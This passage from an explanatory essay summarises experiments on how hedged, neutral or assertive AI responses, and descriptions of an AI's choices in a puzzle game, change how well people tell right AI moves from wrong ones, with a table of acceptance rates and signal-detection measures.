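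Hedging can also make people discount good advice. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how far they believed factual claims and agreed with opinions, before and after reading an AI response. The researchers had a language model phrase the responses in a hedged, neutral or assertive tone without changing the content. On a 100-point scale, people moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an assertive one.

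The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this, so when hedging weakened its influence, it made their judgements less accurate. This also means the experiment can't show whether hedging protects people from wrong answers.

### Hedges in the right places

Researchers disagree about whether an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) showed that hedging helps people catch mistakes or only makes them less willing to accept any answer. Some answers in the experiment began with "I'm not sure, but...". Wu and colleagues write that such phrases reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) write in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Both descriptions could be true if people accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

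Poelitz and colleagues' own study gives a much clearer answer. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it out of 24 similar-looking pieces. The person can't see what GPT-4.1 has picked. In the study, 210 people read these exchanges and decided whether to let each move stand. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

One group read the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the person's description. A second group's messages also described the piece the AI had picked. Two more groups read these descriptions with hedges added to some of them. For one group, the researchers hedged about half of the moves they knew to be wrong. For the other, they hedged moves where the model's stated probabilities were spread over many pieces. A fifth group read the original messages but could see the board.

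| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ (derived) | c (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

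The two hedged versions have almost the same *c*, so both made people about equally wary, but they differ greatly in d′. When the hedges marked real errors, people could tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. When the hedges came from the model's uncertainty, people accepted fewer right moves than with the description alone, but not significantly fewer wrong ones.

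The first kind of hedge is impossible outside an experiment, since a system that could identify its wrong moves wouldn't make them. The second kind was barely better than chance. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. People had no way of knowing this, and when a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

Hedging some moves may also have made people worse at judging the unhedged ones. People accepted 62% of the wrong moves that were left unhedged, compared with 56% of the same moves when no hedges were shown at all. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if people took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the move was right. People could make the same assumption about unmarked words and blue boxes.

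Describing the piece the AI had chosen helped people more than the AI's hedges did. The description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged. Someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI has placed a blue one can see the mistake without a confidence score.

Better estimates of uncertainty would make hedges more useful, but some mistakes are hard to detect with any such estimate. When the researchers put look-alike pieces on the board, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, while the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. Its probability had mostly moved from the right piece to a single look-alike instead of spreading over both, so a hedge that depends on that spread won't appear.

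A model could also respond with a question instead of hedging. Of the three models that Poelitz and colleagues tested on images of the board, GPT-5 did this most often, on 17% of instructions, compared with 6% for the newer GPT-5.5 and under 4% for GPT-4.1. Nearly all the questions named the pieces that could be confused. GPT-5 responded with a question on 22% of the moves that GPT-4.1 had got wrong in the original games and 11% of those it had got right, but showed no such difference when given a text description of the board. A question like "Do you mean the spiral with the dark centre?" gives the person something specific to correct, as a misplaced box does, and the person knows the answer.
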